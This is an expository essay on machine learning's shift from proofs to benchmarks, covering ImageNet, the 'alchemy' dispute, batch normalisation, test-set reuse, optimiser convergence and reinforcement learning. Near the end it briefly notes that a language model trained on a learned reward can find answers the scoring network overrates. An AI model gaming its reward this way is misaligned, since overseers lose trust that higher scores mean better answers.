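In the early 2000s support vector machines had better proofs than neural networks, and on some well-known problems better results too. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) compared error rates on handwritten digits from ZIP codes. A support vector machine misread 4.1% of the test digits, a neural network designed for the task 5.1%, and Breiman's own random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, 6.2%. Neural networks did well on other data. On a larger set of digits, a support vector machine reached 1.1%, but Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported 0.8% in 1998 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

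Few researchers followed up on that result. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012 (quoted in Dotan and Milli, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, 2019). One common objection was that a neural network's loss is not convex, so the outcome of training might depend on its starting weights. Breiman had trained a small network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct minima. But all of them had about the same test error, which suggests that the missing guarantee mattered less than it seemed to.

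The revival of deep learning is usually dated to 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train a deep network well by first training its layers one at a time. The method was practical, but they did not prove that the finished network would be close to the best one.

### Accuracy first

Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed a particular formula plus random noise had produced their data, and drew conclusions from the fitted formula. The other 2% treated the source of the data as unknown and judged a method by its accuracy on a test set. He had adopted the second approach on consulting jobs such as predicting from a chemical measurement whether a compound contained chlorine. His decision tree, trained on 25,000 compounds, was right about 95% of the time on 5,000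 others. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what model he had assumed for the data.

Learning theory was on Breiman's side of this divide. He noted that its only assumption was i.i.d. data, and he credited Vapnik's bounds with leading to the support vector machine. So in 2001 a researcher could insist on test accuracy and still value proofs. When accuracy and understanding conflicted, Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method worked. In deep learning, accuracy would improve much faster than the understanding of why the methods worked.

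### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. An entry could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

The winner in 2010 had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. According to the organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error that year was 16.4%. The runner-up, which used simpler classifiers on image features that people had designed by hand, had 26.2%. (AlexNet's better-known figure of 15.3% comes from a version with extra training data.)

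A gap of ten points was far too large to be luck, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.43 points for the test set of 100,000 images. The finite-class bound was useless here because it comes to about 2,350% for AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights at 32 bits each.

Progress after that was quick. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

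Hardware and data had changed since the 1990s. Training a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly, and AlexNet trained on two of them in under a week. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI estimate that the computation behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Companies wrote free software that calculated the slopes automatically, so more people could try more networks.

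Researchers also changed what they accepted as a reason to adopt a method. Breiman had complained that statistics journals seldom printed estimates of predictive accuracy, but in machine learning these estimates became the main evidence for a method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" that a new algorithm has to beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, a shared data set with a fixed way of scoring. A reviewer could check a benchmark score without following a proof, and an author without a proof could still publish.

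Lipton (2015), in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, tried to explain why the methods with the best guarantees were no longer the most accurate. Guarantees usually leave out approximation error, because they compare a function only with the best one in its class, which may itself be poor. They also cover worst cases that real data may never resemble, and many depend on assumptions about the data that are known to be false. Large labelled data sets reduced the danger of overfitting, and researchers could measure typical performance on held-out data. But Lipton added that the most valuable algorithms in practice were arguably still linear regression, logistic regression and *k*-means clustering, which theorists understand well.

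Dotan and Milli doubt that the switch was as neutral as benchmark scores suggest. The best method may depend on how much data is available, so the choice of benchmark partly decides which method wins. ImageNet had more data than most problems offer, and its success encouraged researchers to evaluate methods where data and computing power were abundant. This is a good argument against treating deep learning as better everywhere, but the ten-point lead was still real on problems like ImageNet, and companies had many such problems.

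### The alchemy dispute

By 2017 the gap between results and explanations was wide enough to cause a public argument. At NIPS, the field's main conference (now NeurIPS), Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received the Test of Time Award for a paper on kernel methods. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* had reduced the computation these methods need. It represented each example as a list of random features whose dot products approximate the kernel's similarities, and it proved bounds on the approximation error. With 1,000 features per example, a dataset of 100,000 examples requires 100 million numbers instead of five billion pairwise similarities.

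In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with achievements such as advances in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. They had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi wrote that "alchemy is fine" for photo-sharing, in a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, but he worried that systems built this way were starting to affect health care and public debate.

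Rahimi's technical complaints were mostly about gradient descent. A colleague's training run had collapsed after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers. Two user reports showed that adding the same numbers in a different order could send training to a very different solution. On a small two-layer network, gradient descent failed to settle at a local minimum. Rahimi's other main example was batch normalisation, a nearly universal technique that he said nobody understood.

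LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had led the field to drop neural networks for over ten years in favour of "provable" convex methods. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

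LeCun's history is partly right. Neural networks did lack convergence guarantees, and the 1998 digit recognition results deserved more attention than they got. But Breiman, who cared most about accuracy, reported in 2001 that support vector machines predicted better than neural networks, so researchers had empirical as well as theoretical reasons to prefer them. The training sets and processors that later favoured networks did not exist yet.

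A theorist's blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, conceded that practical work shouldn't wait for proofs. But it argued that someone who wants to understand a problem, rather than get a practical result, does well to start with the cases that are easiest to analyze.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. Rahimi replied within hours that by rigour he meant simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun liked the idea but warned that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as the three-body problem in astronomy has no general closed-form solution. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht then asked for better experiments more than for more mathematics. They wanted researchers to isolate one cause at a time, as physicists do, and they did not want the field to slow down. They complained that "empiricism" had come to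 mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked.

Rahimi and Recht also corrected their examples. The rounding change had turned a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 into 1, which makes Adam divide by zero. The collapse therefore came from a software bug and was not evidence about the algorithm. Another critic thought the two-layer example was unreasonably lopsided, with a condition number (a measure of how unequally a problem responds in different directions) of $10^{20}$. Rahimi and Recht reran it with $10^5$ and saw similar behaviour.

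According to the addendum, practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. An optimiser that lowers training loss faster may then give a worse test error, because people selected the design to suit the old optimiser. Bottou and Bousquet had found a similar conflict on convex problems, but there it came from limited computing time.

### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique at Google. Networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each unit in a layer, batch normalisation subtracts the unit's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation:

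$$\hat x_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y_i=\gamma\hat x_i+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four, the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training also adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$, so the network can undo the normalisation where that helps.

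With batch normalisation, an ImageNet network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever earlier layers change, the distribution of a later layer's inputs changes too, and that layer has to adapt again. Normalising the inputs should keep their distribution steadier. This explanation was plausible and became standard, but the speed-up alone couldn't confirm it because the technique changes several things at once.

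Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. They trained three versions of an image network, one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with it followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. The noise made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the plain one. If stability were the reason for the gain, the noise should have removed most of it. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

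They then tried a broader definition of the shift, in case the stability of means and variances was the wrong thing to measure. For each layer, they measured how much updating all the earlier layers changed its gradient. By this measure, batch normalisation often *increased* the shift.

Santurkar and colleagues instead attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to smoothness. Early in training, it reduced how much the slopes changed along the direction of each step by a factor of nearly a hundred, so larger steps were safe. Similarly, in the convex proofs, a smaller constant *L* permits a larger step size of 1/*L*. Santurkar and colleagues proved an improvement of this kind under stated conditions. However, the convex proofs require the bound *L* to hold everywhere, and the measurements covered only points near the training path. Other normalisation schemes smoothed the loss and sped up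 training similarly, even though they made the layers' inputs less stable.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another explanation besides smoothness. Part of batch normalization's benefit may come from separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each on its own.

Rahimi was therefore right about batch normalisation, whose accepted explanation had gone three years without a decisive test and then failed one. LeCun was also right that engineers had lost little by using the method in the meantime. The deciding experiment was exactly the kind the addendum had requested, but such experiments have since become harder to run on the largest models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that machine learning traditionally relied on repeated controlled experiments at full scale. Training a leading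 language model three times to test one idea would be extremely expensive.

### What a test set guarantees after many uses

The held-out test replaced the proof as the field's standard of evidence. Hoeffding's inequality still limits how far a fixed model's test accuracy is likely to be from its true accuracy, however many weights the model has. The union bound used for finite classes extends this guarantee to many models, provided researchers choose them all in advance. On 50,000 test images, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.6 points for one model and 1.3 points for a million.

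Researchers look at a model's test score, change something and test again, so the next model depends on the test set. In a contrived example of the harm this can do, a researcher submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no task with 10,000 test examples. Each set scores close to 50%. The researcher then reverses all the answers in any set that scored below 50% and lets the 1,000 sets vote on each example. The vote will score about 60% on this test set, but its accuracy on new examples is still 50%. That gap is 10 points, whereas the margin of error for 1,000 models chosen in advance would have been 2.3 points.

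Popular benchmarks looked vulnerable to a milder version of this. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and had online workers check the labels under nearly the original instructions.

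| Model (ImageNet) | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Method from before deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet a straight line fitted the results well:

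$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%$$

The slope is evidence against overfitting to the test set. If later models had gained mainly by exploiting quirks of the original images, their lead should have shrunk on new ones, and the slope would be below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

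With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point of the 12-point drop. The researchers' leading explanation is a small distribution shift. When they kept only the photographs that the most workers had matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points above the original instead of 12 below. The images in both versions had correct labels and came from the same pool. So the original scores could be accurate for the original source of images and still be more than ten points too high for a careful imitation of it.

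One possible explanation for why years of reuse did so little damage is that researchers may pay attention only to clear improvements. This would work roughly like the Ladder, a scoring system proposed by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that announces a new score only if it clearly beats the record. Under the Ladder, random answers like those above would never set a record, so they would reveal almost nothing. Another possibility is that the networks people train resemble one another, so there are fewer distinct models to overfit with than it seems. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

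### Benchmarks since language models

Hardt, now at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has tried to turn such findings into a theory of why benchmarks work. In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking the test set away, but machine learning researchers published it online. This worked because model rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot, which is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. The main ImageNet architectures, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

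Language models have weakened this defence because they train on text from the web, which may include the test questions. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a small, old model trained on public test sets scored 92.0% on MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, while the best model on the leaderboard had 80.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 1.1 points for MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, but it doesn't apply to a model trained on the answers. Hardt's essay recommends training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that none is better prepared than the others.

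Another remedy is to collect new questions, especially ones that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds of this.

A language model also does many tasks, so a leaderboard has many possible winners. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that this undermines the protection of the Ladder. The test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k* when the number of criteria is fixed, but the worst case requires on the order of $\sqrt k$ examples once the number of criteria is proportional to log *k*. With more criteria, more submissions count as improvements, and each one reveals something about the test set.

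One attack on four real language-model benchmarks submitted thousands of random rules for choosing between two models on each question, then combined the rules by vote. When the leaderboard showed task scores for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the attack produced an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard showed only a single overall score, the rate was 49%. Nobody knows how often ordinary development produces such false winners by accident, and the $\sqrt k$ result describes a worst case of the kind that did not occur on ImageNet.

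Even a clean test set may measure something other than its name implies. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for supposedly different capabilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one. The accuracy ranking on one widely used test of social bias was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Companies often report that accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model.

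## Convergence guarantees and the training of deep networks, 2014 to 2026

In December 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam and a proof that it converges. Adam became the most popular optimiser for neural networks, but the proof contained an error. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), first presented in 2018, gave a simple convex problem on which Adam goes to the worst available point. Practitioners kept using Adam, and GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with it or a close variant.

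Classical convergence proofs assume that the loss is convex, that the step size is small enough for the loss's curvature, that the gradient estimate used at each step is correct on average, and that the training examples come from a fixed distribution. Deep networks violate the first two assumptions. Adam violates the third by rescaling the gradients, and reinforcement learning violates the fourth because the data distribution changes as the model learns.

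### Without convexity

Suppose the loss *f* is *L*-smooth but not convex. A gradient step of size 1/*L* still lowers it by at least $|\nabla f|^2/(2L)$. All these decreases together cannot exceed the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $f^*$, so after *N* steps

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}|\nabla f(w_k)|^2\le\frac{2L\,(f(w_1)-f^*)}{N}$$

If *L* = 100 and the run starts 10 above the minimum, a million steps bring the average squared gradient down to 0.002. Halving the gradient's length takes four times as many steps. In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved a version of this result for noisy gradients, where halving the gradient's length eventually takes sixteen times as many steps. Their method returns a randomly chosen point from the run because the bound applies to the average over all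 steps, not the last step.

The bound limits the slope but does not limit the loss. Suppose the two-message spam filter has one hidden unit, so that its score is $v\max(0,\,wx+b)$. If training starts at *w* = *b* = −1, the unit receives −3 for the spam message and −1 for the harmless one, and it outputs zero for both. Small changes to the weights leave both scores at zero, so every slope is zero and gradient descent never moves. This point fully meets the theorem's standard, but its training loss is 1, and other weights would reduce it to 0.5.

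Saddle points are less of a problem than plateaus like this one. For a network with two layers of one weight each, the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has a saddle point at the origin, where its value is 0.5, while its minimum is 0. With small steps, gradient descent ends at the origin only if it starts with $w_1=-w_2$ exactly, which has probability zero for a random start. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves a similar result for some flatter saddles.

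Avoiding saddles does not guarantee reaching the lowest loss. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam and stochastic gradient descent can fail to reach it when they train networks built from units like the one above. This failure may matter little in practice, since Breiman's 32 minima all had about the same test error. Other proofs show that gradient descent does reach zero training loss in very wide networks whose weights barely move.

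### The edge of stability

The nonconvex theorem still requires a step size below 2/*L*. A parabola shows why. Let $f(x)=\tfrac12ax^2$, where *a* is the curvature. The slope is *ax*, so a step of size η gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

With η = 0.1 and *a* = 19, each step multiplies *x* by −0.9, so *x* crosses the minimum every time but lands closer to it. With *a* = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps *x* is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at *a* = 2/η = 20.

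The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction in which the weights move. The sharpness, *S*, is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Since gradient descent trains networks successfully, the natural explanation was that *S* stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network on 5,000 images, using all of them at every step. The step size was 0.01, so the stability threshold for the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) was 2/0.01, or 200. The sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then swung back and forth more and more widely, as they would on a parabola too sharp for the step size, and the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness then hovered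 at or just above the threshold, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite frequent short rises. Other architectures behaved the same way.

The classical method of finding *L* and then choosing a step size to suit it fails here because the sharpness adjusts to the step size. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold. A small enough step size keeps the sharpness below the threshold, but it makes training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a stable step size and 1,000 with a larger one. On a standard image network, training with extremely small steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a step size would have to be below 0.0009 to be safe throughout.

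These experiments used the whole training set for each step. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although step size and batch size still strongly affect it.

### Central flows

On a parabola, swings that start to grow will grow forever because the curvature is fixed, but in a network the curvature depends on the weights. A simple example is $f=\tfrac12sx^2$, where training adjusts the curvature *s* as well as *x*. With a step size of 0.1 and starting values of *x* = 0.1 and *s* = 21, the swings in *x* grow by about 10% per step. The slope with respect to *s* is $\tfrac12x^2$, so each step also lowers *s* by $0.05x^2$, which is negligible until *x* is large. After about 35 steps, *x* has reached 1.5 in size, the loss has risen from 0.1 to 22, and *s* has dropped below 20. The swings then die away, and the loss falls almost to zero with *s* at about 18.9.

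In a real network, training usually pushes the sharpness back up, so the cycle repeats. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for the average path through these cycles. When the weights swing in one direction only, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla f(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla f)}{|\nabla S|^2}$$

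The extra term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps the sharpness at 2/η, where it is observed to stay. This determines the formula for $\sigma^2$, so the equation has no constants to fit. A more general version handles swings in several directions at once.

The equation predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve, which is the loss on the central path plus $\sigma^2/\eta$. The predictions were accurate for several kinds of network. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also proved that the loss along the central path never rises, even though the loss in actual training does. The proof recovers part of what the classical theory offered, but it doesn't guarantee that the path ends at a low loss.

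The derivation of the flow is informal and covers only training on all the examples at once. The flow's predictions become less accurate with very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Rigorous results exist for simpler functions. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a function and proves why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Work on a general explanation continues, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). As of 2024, nobody could explain why the sharpness rises to begin with.

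### Adam's counterexample

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its slopes $g_t$ and one of their squares:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

It then moves the weight by $-\alpha\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where α is the step size. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The division enlarges the steps for weights with small slopes. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how long old slopes influence the averages.

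In the counterexample, a single parameter *x* can range from −1 to 1. The loss at each step is a straight line, and its slope repeats in the cycle 3, −1, −1. These slopes add up to +1, so the best choice is *x* = −1. With $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, once $v$ has settled into a cycle, the moves in multiples of the step size are as follows.

| Slope | $v$ | Move by gradient descent | Move by Adam |
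|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Total | | −1 | +0.68 |

Gradient descent drifts towards the best point, but Adam drifts the other way until it reaches *x* = 1, the worst point. The large slope raises $v$ immediately, so Adam divides that slope by almost 3. By the time the small slopes arrive, $v$ has mostly fallen again, so Adam divides them by much less.

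Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that the effective step size $\alpha/\sqrt{v_t}$ never grows, but it grows whenever $v$ falls quickly enough. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant called AMSGrad, which replaces $v_t$ with the largest $v$ so far. Tran and Le (2019) showed that AMSGrad's convergence proof was also faulty, and repaired it, in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. AMSGrad has better guarantees than Adam, but Adam is still more widely used.

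A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is far from the usual values of 0.95 to 0.999. However, Reddi and colleagues also proved that for every fixed pair of settings with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some convex problem. Heilman and Mohanty removed that condition in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), using slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with a small δ that depends on the settings. The excess loss in their example averages 2δ/3 per step, so it may be tiny.

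Their result also covers Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix by about the same amount in all directions. With a single weight, Muon keeps only the sign of the averaged slope, so it takes one step down and two up in every cycle.

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why such examples cause so little trouble in practice. Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings and then construct a problem on which it fails to converge, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Likewise, no single step size makes gradient descent work on every function, though a suitable one exists for each smooth function.

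Zhang and colleagues proved that, for data divided into *n* batches, Adam gets close to points with zero gradient if $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $1-\beta_2$ is at most of order $1/n^5$. It reaches such a point exactly only if every batch's gradient is zero there. With a thousand batches, the theorem requires $1-\beta_2$ to be at most $10^{-15}$, up to a constant factor, but GPT-3 used 0.05, so the theorem does not explain the settings used in practice.

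It does correctly call for a larger $\beta_2$ when batches are small. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best $\beta_2$ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 with batches of 64 and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more. They also proved that Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is too small, though Heilman and Mohanty point out that this proof doesn't seem to cover all the settings it should.

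AI systems can now produce convergence proofs in large numbers. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a formal "Setup" fixes the assumptions, the information the optimiser may use and the accuracy it must reach. AI agents then look for an algorithm and a proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. The framework has produced more than 100 new results.

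One of these results covers Adam when the noise in the computed gradients is heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. Reaching a point where the gradient has length ε takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient calculations if the noise has finite variance, and more if its tails are heavier. Lean can confirm that this follows from the Setup, but not that a particular network satisfies it. The result also still guarantees only a point with a small gradient.

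### Which assumptions hold in real training

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) used actual training runs to measure the quantities that the proofs depend on. The convex proofs bound the excess loss, $f(w_t)-f(w^*)$, by the product $\nabla f(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)$. The researchers summed both quantities over a run and divided the total of the products by the total excess loss, using the final weights of an earlier run as $w^*$.

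For a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. A positive ratio below 1 only loosens the bound, by a factor of ten at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the ratio stayed above 0.5. For BERT, an early language model, it was between 0.1 and 1. For GPT-2 it was negative, and the convex argument failed similarly on ImageNet. Convex analysis could therefore explain some successful runs with non-convex losses, but not deep learning in general.

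Standard nonconvex proofs rely on a different quantity, the product of each step and the slope at the new point. Tran and colleagues computed it after each step, using fresh data to measure the slope. The proofs lead one to expect a negative product, meaning the loss is still falling in the direction of the step, but the average was positive in almost every deep learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on one data set, where the average also became positive when they shuffled the data.

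The parabola shows how training can succeed anyway. With *a* = 15 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from *x* = 1 to *x* = −0.5. The slope there is −7.5 and the step was −1.5, so their product is positive. The step overshot the minimum but ended closer to it, so the loss still fell from 7.5 to 1.9. Tran and colleagues found that in larger networks, too, curvature rose when the step size fell, much as it does at the edge of stability.

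They also tested a possible replacement for the standard argument. If the optimiser multiplies each step by a random number from a certain distribution, a related product equals the change in loss on average, even for functions that are not smooth. In runs with GPT-2, the product and the change in loss matched closely. Proofs based on this identity would avoid the assumption that failed, but would require a small change to the optimiser.

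### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. The example with *s* and *x* recovered from a spike by itself, but a large training run may not, so engineers take precautions. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. GPT-3 and Llama 2 both used a limit of 1.0, so clipping would shorten a gradient of length 5 to length 1. Warm-up starts with very small steps and gradually enlarges them, over the first 2,000 steps for Llama 2 and the first 10,000 for BERT, according to the training reports that Heilman and Mohanty quote.

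These measures do not always prevent spikes in the training loss. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes about twenty spikes despite gradient clipping. The engineers restarted training from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no spike when the engineers used them with a different saved copy, so the data alone did not cause the spikes.

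In 2025, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer and scaled down certain weights whenever the scores inside the model's attention layers grew too large. It reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that the method worked for that model, but the result is empirical and doesn't guarantee that the method will work for the next one.

### Reinforcement learning

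In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. Q-learning, one of the classic methods, keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. When the system receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

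The discount γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values if the system tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The table converges mainly because replacing every entry with its exact target multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds of replacement reduce that error to about 0.5% of its original size or less.

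A table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible for chess or conversation. Practitioners therefore use a function with adjustable weights, and the proof no longer applies because an update to one state also changes the estimates for others. For example, a function might assign the value *w* to state A and 2*w* to state B. A always leads to B, B ends the game, and neither step gives a reward, so the correct values are both zero, and *w* = 0 produces them. But with γ = 0.9, an update at A has a target of 1.8*w*, so a step size of 0.1 raises *w* by 8%. After 100 such updates, *w* is about 2,200 times its starting value.

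Updates at B would have pulled *w* back towards zero. *w* diverges because training uses only moves out of A, which is a different mix of moves from the one the system meets when it plays. Training on old experience, or on experience from another system, can create such a mismatch.

Some convergence guarantees still hold in restricted settings. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) gives convergence rates for data that come from one continuing run, in which each observation depends on the one before. It analyses AMSGrad rather than Adam, because Adam may fail to converge even on convex problems.

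Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. The language model produces its own training data, so the data change with every update. Ghadimi and Lan mention problems of this kind, in which the parameters affect the distribution of outcomes, and note that such problems are usually nonconvex even when the loss for each outcome is convex.

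This process has no end-to-end guarantee comparable to the one for table-based Q-learning. Under suitable assumptions, one can prove that training approaches a point where the expected score has almost no slope. Even a proof that training reached the highest possible score would not show that the answers were good, because a model can find answers that the scoring network overrates.

### What the missing guarantee costs

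After the field switched from convex methods to neural networks, researchers could no longer calculate in advance how long to train or how far the result might be from the optimum. Engineers also cannot use classical theory to choose the step size, as Khodak points out, so they rely on smaller trial runs and earlier models' settings.

In ordinary training, the lack of a convergence guarantee mainly risks wasting money and time. Engineers can watch the training loss, and if a run diverges they can stop it and go back to a saved copy. Once the loss is low, they have little need for a proof that it would fall.

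The loss curve is a poorer substitute for the unique solution that a convex method can offer. The objective of a support vector machine has a single best weight vector, so any two solvers that converge return essentially the same filter. A deep network can reach the same training loss with many different functions, and the starting weights, batch size and step size all affect which one it learns. In the central-flow equation, for example, a larger step size confines training to regions of lower sharpness. The weights may not settle at one point, although *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) describes how statistics of the learned function can still stabilise. Two networks with the same low training loss may therefore classify a new message differently, and a convergence guarantee for the loss alone would not show which is right.

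## Test-error guarantees and networks that can fit noise, 2016 to 2026

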